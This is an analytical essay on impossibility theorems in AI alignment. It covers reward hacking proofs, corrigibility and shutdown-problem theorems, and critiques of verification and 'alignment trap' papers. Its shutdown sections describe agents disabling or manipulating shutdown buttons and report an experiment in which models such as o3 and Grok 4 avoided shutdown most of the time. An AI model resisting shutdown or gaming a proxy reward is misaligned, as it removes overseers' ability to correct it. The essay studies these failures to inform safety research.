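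*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy for hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would give each model a lower score for using the remedy.

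## Reward hacking and shutdown as tests of the patterns

The four patterns come from logic, statistics and voting theory. Two requirements that arose within alignment show how widely the patterns apply. One is that a *proxy*, a stand-in for the reward the designers care about, should be safe to maximise. The other is that a capable agent should accept shutdown.

### Proxies that are safe to maximise

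*Reward hacking* happens when an agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the *true reward*. In one racing game, an AI steered its boat in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

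Two kinds of proxy are obviously unhackable. A *constant* proxy gives every policy the same value, so it is a trivial solution, like the dictator in Arrow's theorem. An *equivalent* proxy ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other proxy is unhackable if the agent can randomise freely.

A robot with two rooms to clean shows why. It cleans the attic with probability x and the kitchen with probability y. Each clean room is worth 1, so the true reward is x + y on average, but the designers reward only the attic, so the proxy is x. We can draw each policy as a point in a square, with x running across and y running up. Policies with the same proxy value lie on a vertical line, and policies with the same true value lie on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. The two lines through the centre divide the square into four wedges:

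| Wedge | A move from (0.5, 0.5) | Change in proxy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | to (0.6, 0.6) | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Lower right | to (0.6, 0.3) | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Lower left | to (0.4, 0.4) | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Upper left | to (0.4, 0.7) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

In the lower right wedge, the robot raises the proxy by cleaning the attic more often and neglecting the kitchen. This wedge disappears only if the two lines coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction, or if one reward is constant and so has no line.

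The general proof has the same structure:

1. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in situation s, with later times discounted. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a) over all situations and actions, which is linear in these *visit counts*.
2. Suppose the available policies contain an *open set*, which means that for some policy they also include every small change to its action probabilities. These changes can move the visit counts a little in every direction that the environment allows.
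3. Under a reward that isn't constant, policies of equal value have visit counts on a flat surface, like the lines in the square. If the two rewards have different surfaces through the same point, some nearby policy raises one reward and lowers the other.
4. For an unhackable pair, the surfaces must therefore coincide. Since both values are linear, the surfaces are parallel everywhere else, so any two policies that tie under one reward also tie under the other. With the same ties and no reversals, the rewards rank all policies alike.

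The open set is the richness assumption here. In a fixed environment, equivalent rewards differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, which leave behaviour unchanged. Apart from constants, the only unhackable proxies are therefore the true reward and its rescaled or shaped versions.

Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't rule out reward hacking, because both sets still contain open sets. In the square, moving from (0.98, 1) to (1, 0) raises the proxy from 0.98 to its maximum of 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.98 to 1.

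Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It includes policies with a low proxy value and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not find a way to solve climate change. The definition also doesn't depend on how much the true value falls when the proxy rises. If the proxy and the true value never differ by more than η, raising the proxy cannot lower the true value by more than 2η, even if the pair is hackable.

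Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimise, and they recommend validating the resulting policy before using it. The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show that hacking will be common or harmful. An experimental study they cite, by Pan and two colleagues, provides better evidence for that. Optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of the study's nine settings.

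### Finite sets of policies

If the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, only the four policies at the corners of the square remain, and a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic becomes unhackable. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, but the true reward values them equally, so this is not a reversal. No other pair of policies is reversed either.

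An unhackable proxy can easily become hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning the kitchen.

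Skalse and colleagues also proved that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two of the policies have different visit counts. The idea is to turn the true reward R gradually into −R, which reverses every strict preference. The policies' values change continuously, so a preference becomes a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie is the proxy, since it turns a strict preference into a tie without reversing any others.

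*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result. The theorem needs the extra condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, as is always the case with only two policies, every reward rises, falls or stays constant along that line, so the first tie makes the proxy constant.

A computer can store only finitely many policies, so the finite result formally applies to every real system. But if the policies are close together, the first tie occurs after only a small change to the reward, so the proxy from the proof is nearly the same as the true reward. The result therefore doesn't guarantee a proxy that is much easier to write down.

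### Errors in a model of the world

An agent can also have the right reward but a wrong *world model*, its estimate of how the environment responds to its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The linearity argument no longer works because the two models give the same policy different visit counts, so the two values are not linear functions on a common space.

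The paper instead looks at the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. If this direction differs between the two models, some small change raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. If the directions agree throughout an open set, the models rank all policies alike, because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and functions of this kind that agree in a small region agree on the whole space. The new proof also covers reward hacking, which shows that linearity simplifies the argument but isn't required.

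The positive result for finite sets of policies does not extend to world models. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely starting situations and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, one never earns anything, and one earns 1 in the first situation and nothing in the second. The third policy ranks strictly between the other two under every world model, so all models are equivalent and there is no unexploitable pair of non-equivalent models. No error in the model can mislead the agent in this example, although the paper presents the result as bad news. It remains open which finite sets allow a wrong but unexploitable model.

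A positive result is again possible if small reversals don't matter. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. An agent with discount factor β plans about 1/(1 − β) steps ahead. If this number is below √(ε/δ), two policies never have opposite rankings in the model and in reality with a value gap larger than ε in both. For ε = 1, an error of 1 percent allows planning about 10 steps ahead, and planning 100 steps ahead requires an error of about 0.01 percent.

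### The shutdown criteria

An agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a design problem. The designers have one utility function for the normal task and another for shutting down, and want to combine them so that the agent meets five criteria:

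1. It shuts down when someone presses a button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the utility of the normal task.

The simplest combination gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a constant c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10, a press has a probability of one half, and interfering with the button lowers the value of the task by 1. The agent's expected utility is then:

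| Action | c = 4 | c = 10 | c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Make a press impossible | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Make a press certain | 4 | 10 | 16 |

If c is too low, the agent disables the button. If c is too high, the agent gets someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. At c = 10 the agent gains nothing from either, but the right value changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

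Soares and colleagues also examined a variation on Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*. Their variation adjusts a compensating term in the utility function so that the agent always expects the same utility with or without a press. The agent then behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up even the slightest utility to make machinery that it builds obey the button, which violates the fourth criterion. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so the agent may take bad gambles.

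Second, under the variation, the agent may try to manage the news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, then the coin must have landed heads if the button isn't pressed, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third criterion.

These results rule out only particular utility functions, but they reveal a conflict between the last two criteria. If the agent must act exactly like a maximiser of the normal task until someone presses the button, it can't use any resources to keep the button working.

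### Theorems about preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility. In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- *Option set independence*: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on its other options.
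- *Transitivity*: its preferences are transitive, as Arrow requires of the group's ranking.
- *Backward induction*: it predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account now.
- *Better chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly if it prefers a higher chance of X to a higher chance of Y.
- *Indifference to attempted manipulation*: it doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, if everything else is the same.
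- *Indifference to shifted probabilities*: moving probability between prospects that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.

An agent that meets these conditions reliably tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and reliably tries to get it pressed if it prefers to shut down. The three actions lead to the same two outcomes with different probabilities, so the agent picks the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

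The second theorem explains why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. It also assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Consider an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. With zero to five facts in each run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them.

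Interfering with the button usually costs something, and the third theorem deals with this. It concerns agents with at least a little patience. Suppose an agent prefers finding 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to finding 5 on each day, and prefers 5 on each day to 6 today and 3 tomorrow. Compare these with finding 5 facts today and shutting down before tomorrow:

- If the agent prefers 5 and 5 to shutting down, then by transitivity it also prefers 4 and 7. It will give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow.
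- If it prefers shutting down to 5 and 5, it also prefers it to 6 and 3. It will give up a fact today to bring about shutdown tomorrow.
- If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

The theorem shows only that such trades exist. In the first case, the agent also gets a better tomorrow than it started with, so it might not give up a fact just to keep running as before.

Nayebi (2025) states more broadly, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five criteria in every environment that has the following three features. One action shuts the agent down and gives zero reward from then on. Another action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real reward. Some disastrous situations give a positive reward. A maximiser refuses to shut down if it can get any reward by continuing, tampers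 with its reward if it can, and accepts a disaster if a large enough reward follows.

Much of this follows from the set-up. Nayebi fixes the reward for shutdown at zero, which rules out the compensation that Soares and colleagues studied. The proof also has no shutdown button, so an agent that chooses not to shut down is not disobeying anyone.

The central step in all three papers is to construct a situation in which shutdown deprives the agent of something it values. An agent that reliably takes the option it values more will therefore avoid shutdown. In the versions where the agent seeks shutdown, staying on deprives it of something it values.

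### Ways to accept shutdown

Thornley suggests giving up completeness. An agent with a *preferential gap* between two options prefers neither, and unlike with indifference, making one slightly better doesn't create a preference. An agent with gaps between all runs of different lengths could have preferences about how many facts it finds in a run of a given length, but none about when it shuts down.

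Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents did almost as well as possible for each length of game and chose almost randomly between lengths. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this can make an agent much less useful. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that places no value on delaying shutdown must pass up whatever it would gain by delaying it. But if running out of power counts as shutdown, the agent would also have no reason to recharge its battery.

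Nayebi ranks the agent's objectives instead. Waiting for a person's approval comes first, followed by keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights so far apart that the task can never outweigh approval. For example, if the task score lies between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough to make the agent wait. The lowest total it can get by waiting is then −10, and the highest it can get by not waiting is −11.

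This sum is itself a single reward, so the method's success shows how much the impossibility depends on the payoffs Nayebi assumed in proving it. The ranking also requires a limit on the task's value. Over many rounds, the proof needs the weights to outweigh everything that might follow, but no weights can do this if the discount factor is one half or more. Nayebi suggests limiting the rewards in that case.

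In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) give up the third criterion and propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

### Shutdown on request

Thorstad questions whether the problem needs to be this demanding. If the goal is to prevent catastrophe, an agent needs to accept shutdown only when its actions would lead to one and someone asks it to stop. It may also be free to encourage its own shutdown. In Thornley's first theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

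A shutdown request can change an agent's choice in two ways. It may be evidence that continuing is dangerous, in which case the agent may come to prefer shutdown. The first theorem still applies in this case and implies that the agent will try to cause shutdown. The agent may also care about following requests for their own sake. It then isn't indifferent to manipulating the button after a request, so the theorem doesn't apply.

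Both replies assume that the agent's goals are at least roughly right. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and learns to do so with drugs. If people object, it will still resist shutdown, because by its own standard the drugs work. Thornley adds that developers could hardly be confident that they had trained a strong and general enough aversion to manipulating the button. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what training produces, which the theorems can't settle.

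Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models. The models were working through maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent. Requests clearly matter, and their wording can matter a great deal, though only some maths problems were at stake in this experiment.

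### What the proofs share with the four patterns

None of the main proofs is a diagonal argument. Nayebi chooses the environment to defeat the reward function, much as a diagonal argument builds a program to defeat a checker, but the environment never runs the agent on a description of itself. Another result in the same paper does belong to the diagonal family, since it uses a reduction from halting to show that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker may have modified, whether the agent will ever misbehave.

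Underdetermination isn't needed for reward hacking either, because two rewards can conflict even if we know both completely. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar do use it in an argument about shutdown. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, we can take any reward function that favours shutdown and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the result is an equally likely reward function that favours staying on. With many such states, most reward functions the agent could have learned favour staying on. Thorstad objects that what models learn in training does carry over to new situations, which is also the usual answer to a no-free-lunch theorem.

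The shutdown theorems and Arrow's theorem both use transitivity, and option set independence resembles the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the shutdown proofs have no pivotal voter or ballot. The proof about finite sets of policies, which changes a reward gradually until a preference first fails to hold, is closest to the search for a pivotal voter. However, it proves a possibility result rather than an impossibility.

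The closest connection is that the shutdown proofs and the fairness proof both use weighted averages. An agent's expected utility is px + (1 − p)y, where p is the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, x is the value of shutting down, and y is the value of continuing. A group's average score in the fairness proof has the same form, with the base rate as p. The fairness proof takes p as given, but in the shutdown proofs the agent can change it. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere with the button whenever x and y differ by enough to outweigh the utility it loses by interfering.

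## How to tell when an impossibility theorem is trivial

Much of the strength of Nayebi's theorem about shutdown comes from the payoffs it assumes, and other theorems about AI rely on their assumptions in a similar way. A theorem is trivial if its assumptions already contain its conclusion, or if it has no particular bearing on its stated subject. Five checks can help readers detect trivial theorems without following every line of a proof.

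### Five checks

- *Substitution*: does the proof still work if we replace "aligned" with another property? No finite set of tests can prove that a system is aligned on infinitely many inputs. But no such set can prove that it is polite or good at chess either, so the theorem is about tests.
- *Solo failure*: does one requirement fail on its own? Suppose someone proves that no assistant can be cheap, fast and able to write out every fraction as an exact decimal. Cost and speed are irrelevant, because the decimals of 1/3 never end. A pocket calculator fails too, and so does a person with a pencil.
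- *Richness*: does an assumption about what is possible already contain the conclusion? Armstrong and Mindermann call their first theorem "trivial" because it allows a planner that ignores the reward function. The core of the Attribution Impossibility likewise assumes that two models rank features in opposite orders.
- *Tolerance*: does the result survive if we accept small errors or rare failures? Every language model errs on infinitely many questions for some set of facts, but Suzuki and colleagues proved that training can make such errors as improbable as we like.
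- *Scope*: does the theorem concern all programs when we need only one design? No program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Anyone can solve x + 2 = 5.

A theorem that does badly on one check may still be useful. Rice's theorem holds for almost every property of what programs compute, and people use it because it is so general. But anyone who applies it to alignment also needs to argue that the system in question is one of the hard cases.

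### Kleinberg's clustering theorem

Clustering means dividing data into groups of similar items, such as customers with similar habits. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have three simple properties at once. In the paper, a clustering method takes the distance between every two points and divides the points into clusters.

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number, as when we switch from miles to kilometres, doesn't change the clusters.
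- *Consistency*: the clusters also stay the same if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart.
- *Richness*: for every possible division of the points, some distances make the method return it.

With two or more points, a contradiction takes three steps:

1. By richness, some distances d₁ put every point in its own cluster, and other distances d₂ put all the points in one cluster.
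2. Shrink d₁ by a constant factor until every distance is smaller than the corresponding one in d₂. By scale invariance, every point still has its own cluster.
3. We can also reach these distances from d₂ by moving points in the same cluster closer together. By consistency, all the points are then in one cluster.

This proof uses the two least useful clusterings, but excluding them doesn't remove the impossibility if there are at least four points. A slightly longer proof works whenever one clustering subdivides another, as {A}, {B}, {C, D} subdivides {A, B}, {C, D}.

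The theorem passes the solo-failure check, because natural methods satisfy any two of the properties. For example, linking all points less than a kilometre apart is consistent and rich, but doubling every distance can change the result. The trouble is that consistency can require an unnatural clustering. Suppose a method divides a row of houses into six villages, with houses 0.1 km apart within each village and 1 km between neighbouring villages. Now move the villages into three pairs, with 100 km between neighbouring pairs. Only distances between clusters have grown, so a consistent method must still return six clusters, although three now look more natural. *Clustering Redemption* describes the opposite case, in which one cluster shrinks unevenly and splits into two obvious parts.

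In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ben-David and Ackerman (2008) argue that the consistency axiom is stronger than the intuition behind it. Shrinking distances within clusters or stretching distances between them shouldn't make the original clustering any worse, but the axiom also forbids any other clustering from becoming the better choice. They therefore state the axioms for *quality measures*, which score a given clustering of given data. Rescaling all distances must not change the score, shrinking or stretching them as above must not worsen it, and every clustering except the two extremes (a single cluster, or one cluster per point) must score best for some distances.

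These requirements are compatible. One of their measures, the *weakest link*, takes the longest step anyone needs in order to travel between two points in the same cluster, stopping at other points of that cluster on the way. It divides this by the shortest distance between clusters, and lower scores are better. A change of scale cancels out, and consistent moves can only lower the score. To make any chosen clustering the best, set all distances to 1 within its clusters and 10 between them. It then scores 0.1 and every other clustering scores at least 1. (Their published proof uses a different measure. If A is near B and C is near D, that measure can give {A, B}, {C, D} and {A, D}, {B, C} the same score.)

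| | Six villages | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the move | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score after the move | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The six-village clustering is as good as before, but the three pairs have overtaken it.

Ben-David and Ackerman call the impossibility largely an artifact of the formalism, while granting that their version of consistency is weaker. Kleinberg's theorem remains true, and a method that always returns the clustering with the best score violates his version of consistency. That seems a good reason to reject his version, and it was worth finding out. But it doesn't follow that a general theory of clustering is impossible, which is how the theorem is popularly read. None of the five checks would have caught this, so it also helps to ask whether each requirement demands more than the reason given for it justifies.

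### Lewis's triviality result

In *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis gave a short argument that the probability of "if A, then C" (written A → C) does not always equal the conditional probability P(C | A). The equality seems plausible from examples like the throw of a fair die. The natural probability to give "if the number is even, it is a six" is one third, the share of sixes among the even numbers. Lewis's argument supposes that A is compatible with both C and not-C.

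1. Whatever A → C means, if it is an ordinary claim, then P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) · P(C) + P(A → C | not C) · P(not C).
2. The equality should also hold for someone who has just learned C. This person is certain of C, so P(A → C | C) = 1.
3. For someone who has learned not-C, the same reasoning gives P(A → C | not C) = 0.
4. So P(A → C) = P(C), and therefore P(C | A) = P(C).

For the die, this means that one third equals one sixth. The equality can hold in general only if there are never three incompatible possibilities with positive probability, as with a single coin toss. Such probability functions are trivial solutions, but the theorem is far from trivial. It even passes the tolerance check, since for the die the equality must be wrong by at least 9 percentage points either before or after someone learns whether the number is a six.

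In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) still accepted that people's willingness to assert an "if" sentence follows the conditional probability. He wrote that the "nicest explanation" would have been that the meaning of "if" guarantees that the sentence's probability equals the conditional probability. The triviality result ruled this out, so he had to explain the pattern another way.

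Others looked for an assumption to drop. *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results* (Mura, 2021) uses Bruno de Finetti's idea that "if A, then C" is neither true nor false when A is false. Its probability is then the chance that it is true, given that it is true or false. For the die, this is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The first step of the proof fails because odd throws no longer count.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that, on this view, "if it's even, Ann wins, and if it's odd, Bob wins" could never be true, since one half is always undefined. Counting a conjunction as true when one part is true and the other undefined would avoid this, but then adding a tautology to "if it's even, it's a six" would make the sentence true for every odd throw, raising its probability from one third to two thirds.

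Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, instead rejects Lewis's standard for what counts as a requirement of rationality, calling it implausibly strong. After more than forty years, philosophers still disagreed about which assumption of the four-line proof to give up.

### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that training a safe and highly capable AI is impossible, and offers five mathematical arguments. One of them relies on safe functions being rare. If exactly one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of ten bits is safe, a random function has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being safe. But a rare function is hard to find only if the search is random. For example, exactly one of these functions correctly determines whether two five-bit numbers add up to more than 31, and engineers know how to build a calculator that computes it.

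The argument about verification is better, and its proof is sound for perfect safety. For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a system that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. Checking that this system is perfectly safe then means checking that the formula is always true. That problem is coNP-complete, so computer scientists expect every method for it to take impractically long on some formulas.

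Yao then extends the proof to error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where the error rate is the share of inputs on which the system acts unsafely. But a system that fails on even one of its 2ᵐ inputs has an error rate of at least 2⁻ᵐ, so any rate below that must be zero. Yao also states that a standard of one failure in a billion "falls squarely within this intractable region" for complex systems. But 2⁻³⁰ is less than one in a billion, so the standard lies outside the region for systems with 30 or more input bits, and further outside for larger ones. If a system of any size passed about three billion tests drawn at random from real use, we could be 95 percent confident that it meets the standard, unless it can recognise the tests. Yao replies that capable systems seek out rare failures, which is a fair reason to demand perfect safety but doesn't extend the proof to small nonzero error rates.

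A more ambitious theorem is supposed to carry over impossibility results from zero error to every small error. It concerns sets of *measure zero*, which a random choice of parameters hits with probability zero. If the perfectly safe parameter settings have measure zero, Yao concludes, so do the settings with an error rate of at most ε, for any ε above zero. There are four conditions:

- The original argument never uses the special value ε = 0.
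- All the sets involved have a well-defined size.
- A small change in the parameters changes the error rate only slightly.
- The original result covers almost all parameter settings.

For example, a system could have a single parameter between 0 and 1 that equals its error rate. Only the setting 0 is perfectly safe, but 1 percent of the settings have an error rate of at most 1 percent. The example meets the last three conditions, so the result depends on the first. But an argument that never uses ε = 0 already works for every ε, so it needs no theorem to extend it.

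The condition about small changes even undermines Yao's claim that safe systems have measure zero. If a perfectly safe setting exists, all settings close enough to it have an error rate below ε, and in an ordinary parameter space they have positive volume. The proof wrongly treats the systems with error at most ε as a subset of those with error at most some smaller δ, when the inclusion runs the other way. Yao's own simulation is consistent with this correction, since 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372 percent) met a hazard threshold of 1 percent, and there should have been none if such policies had measure zero.

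### A trilemma about certificates

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) sets three requirements for a verifier. A *sound* verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a *complete* one certifies every aligned system, and a *tractable* one runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. One theorem is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable, and another is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Both theorems, and the trilemma Agarwal derives from them, make the same claim, that no verifier has all three properties.

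The theorems rest on different assumptions. One combines Rice's theorem with a known result that checking neural networks is NP-complete, and it passes the substitution check only in the sense that any other non-trivial property could replace alignment. The other nearly assumes its conclusion, since its premise is that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them.

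Agarwal describes these ingredients as well established and presents the combination as new, especially the proof that the two barriers are independent. Agarwal argues that even if checking networks became easy, a verifier could still try only finitely many inputs. But this proof assumes that the verifier can only try inputs, while Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself.

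In the paper's running example, a system has one parameter θ, outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast. Even an outside tester who can't read θ can classify every system correctly, except when θ = 0.05, by trying the single input 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on missed systems avoids this test by moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its inputs. The independence result therefore holds for outside testers but not for verifiers that can read the system.

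Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 on a square of inputs. A fast, sound method certified up to 49 percent of the square but was inconclusive on the whole square. Agarwal takes this to confirm the trilemma, but a slower exact method could check a network this small. The network was right at only 95 percent of grid points, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square.

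Agarwal still offers useful advice, which is that every safety claim should state which of the three properties it gives up and which inputs it covers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites both Yao and Agarwal to support the claim in its title, but concedes that they offer "general worst-case results" and that restricted systems may be easy to verify. That concession matters because developers can choose which systems to build.

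### Impossibility theorems as design specifications

Guo (2026) is more optimistic in *The Deterministic Horizon*: "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." Guo calls an impossibility result a specification if designers can compute where the limit lies from what they can observe, the penalty for crossing it is quantified, and the result leads to a rule about what to do instead.

The main example is a limit on how many steps of reasoning a transformer, the usual type of language model, can carry out reliably without tools. Guo's formula gives about 27 steps for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For tasks well beyond that, the designer should use an external tool. This could be good advice, but the number doesn't come from the impossibility proof, which only bounds how the limit grows with model size, up to an unknown constant. Guo obtained the constant by fitting a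 curve to measurements of twelve models.

Guo says that one way the view could fail is if no definition is both strict enough to exclude trivial negative results and flexible enough to include the intended examples. Guo's definition seems to fail this test. The fractions that a calculator can't display exactly are those whose denominator, in lowest terms, has a prime factor other than 2 and 5. Anyone can calculate the resulting rounding error, and the rule is to display 1/3 as a fraction. This result meets all three conditions but is still trivial. Guo also counts Arrow's theorem as a precedent, although it doesn't quantify how badly a voting rule must fail.

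Another of Guo's tests is whether two specifications together guarantee more than either does alone. Guo proves that two combinations do, reports an obstacle to a third and leaves four open, so the view may still be a productive research programme. But whether a theorem yields a good design rule and whether it is trivial are separate questions.

### Short proofs, checked proofs and cheap proofs

The length of a proof is a poor guide to whether a theorem is trivial. Lewis's argument takes four lines and the fairness theorem needs only school algebra, yet neither result is trivial. A long proof can hide the fact that the conclusion follows from one assumption alone.

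Machine checking can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but not whether the theorem is trivial. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a library of research papers in economics and computation that AI has translated into Lean. Lean also cannot confirm that a translated statement matches the paper's intended meaning, and Garg finds that errors are most common in translation. People therefore review a short file of definitions and theorems, while Lean checks the proofs.

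A theorem can be trivial even if its translation into Lean is perfect. Lean would reject Yao's backwards inclusion, but it would accept a theorem that has Agarwal's assumption about identical behaviour as a premise. Lean could still help with the substitution check. If a proof compiles after someone replaces the definition of "aligned" with an arbitrary property, the theorem isn't specifically about alignment.

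Proofs are also becoming cheap. Garg's library has 986,391 lines of Lean and covers 20 papers in full. Translating one paper uses about a week of a $200-a-month AI subscription, or roughly $50. The person who proves an impossibility theorem about AI usually also chooses its requirements, and can adjust them until the proof works. An old conjecture, by contrast, was stated before it was proved, and people already wanted to know the answer. AI also makes adjusting the requirements faster. The number of correct theorems with alarming titles will probably grow much faster than the number of informative ones, so readers will need to put more of their effort into examining the assumptions.

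### Rating the theorems

In the table, *strong* means the conclusion goes well beyond the assumptions and bears on realistic systems. *Narrow* means the conclusion is informative only for unusual designs or very strict requirements. *Thin* means the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion.

| Theorem | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Strong | It covers nearly every property of what programs compute, though not every design |
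| Alfonseca and colleagues on containment | Narrow | It needs systems whose harmfulness depends on arbitrary computations |
| Pérez-Acle on time limits | Strong | It holds for finite runs and gives the cost of checking |
| Xu and colleagues on hallucination | Narrow | It puts no lower limit on how often errors occur |
| The Löbian obstacle | Narrow | It affects systems that act only on proofs |
| Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem | Thin | It allows every planner |
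| Armstrong and Mindermann on simplicity | Strong | It blocks the most obvious way around their first theorem |
| Everitt and colleagues on regret | Thin | It allows every corruption of the reward signal |
| Santos-Grueiro on behavioural tests | Thin | It assumes two models that differ only where nobody tests |
| Bilodeau and colleagues on attribution | Strong | Its richness assumption concerns only the models, and common methods also fail in experiments |
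| The Attribution Impossibility | Thin | Its core assumes the disagreement, though surveys show that disagreement is common |
| Sutter and colleagues on causal abstraction | Strong | The map must give the right output after every replacement |
| Arrow's theorem | Strong | Dropping any one requirement allows a rule without a dictator |
| Ge and colleagues on reward models | Strong | It concerns a training method in wide use |
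| Kleinberg and colleagues on risk scores | Strong | It needs no richness assumption and has an approximate version |
| Kalai and Vempala on hallucination | Strong | It gives an error rate, but only for calibrated models and facts without a pattern |
| Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking | Narrow | It counts every reversal, however small or unlikely |
| Thornley on shutdown | Narrow | It shows that harmful trades exist, but not that they are large |
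| Nayebi on shutdown | Thin | It chooses payoffs that make shutdown a loss |
| Yao on small errors | Unproved | The proof reverses an inclusion |
| Agarwal on certificates | Thin | It restates known limits, and its independence claim covers only outside testers |
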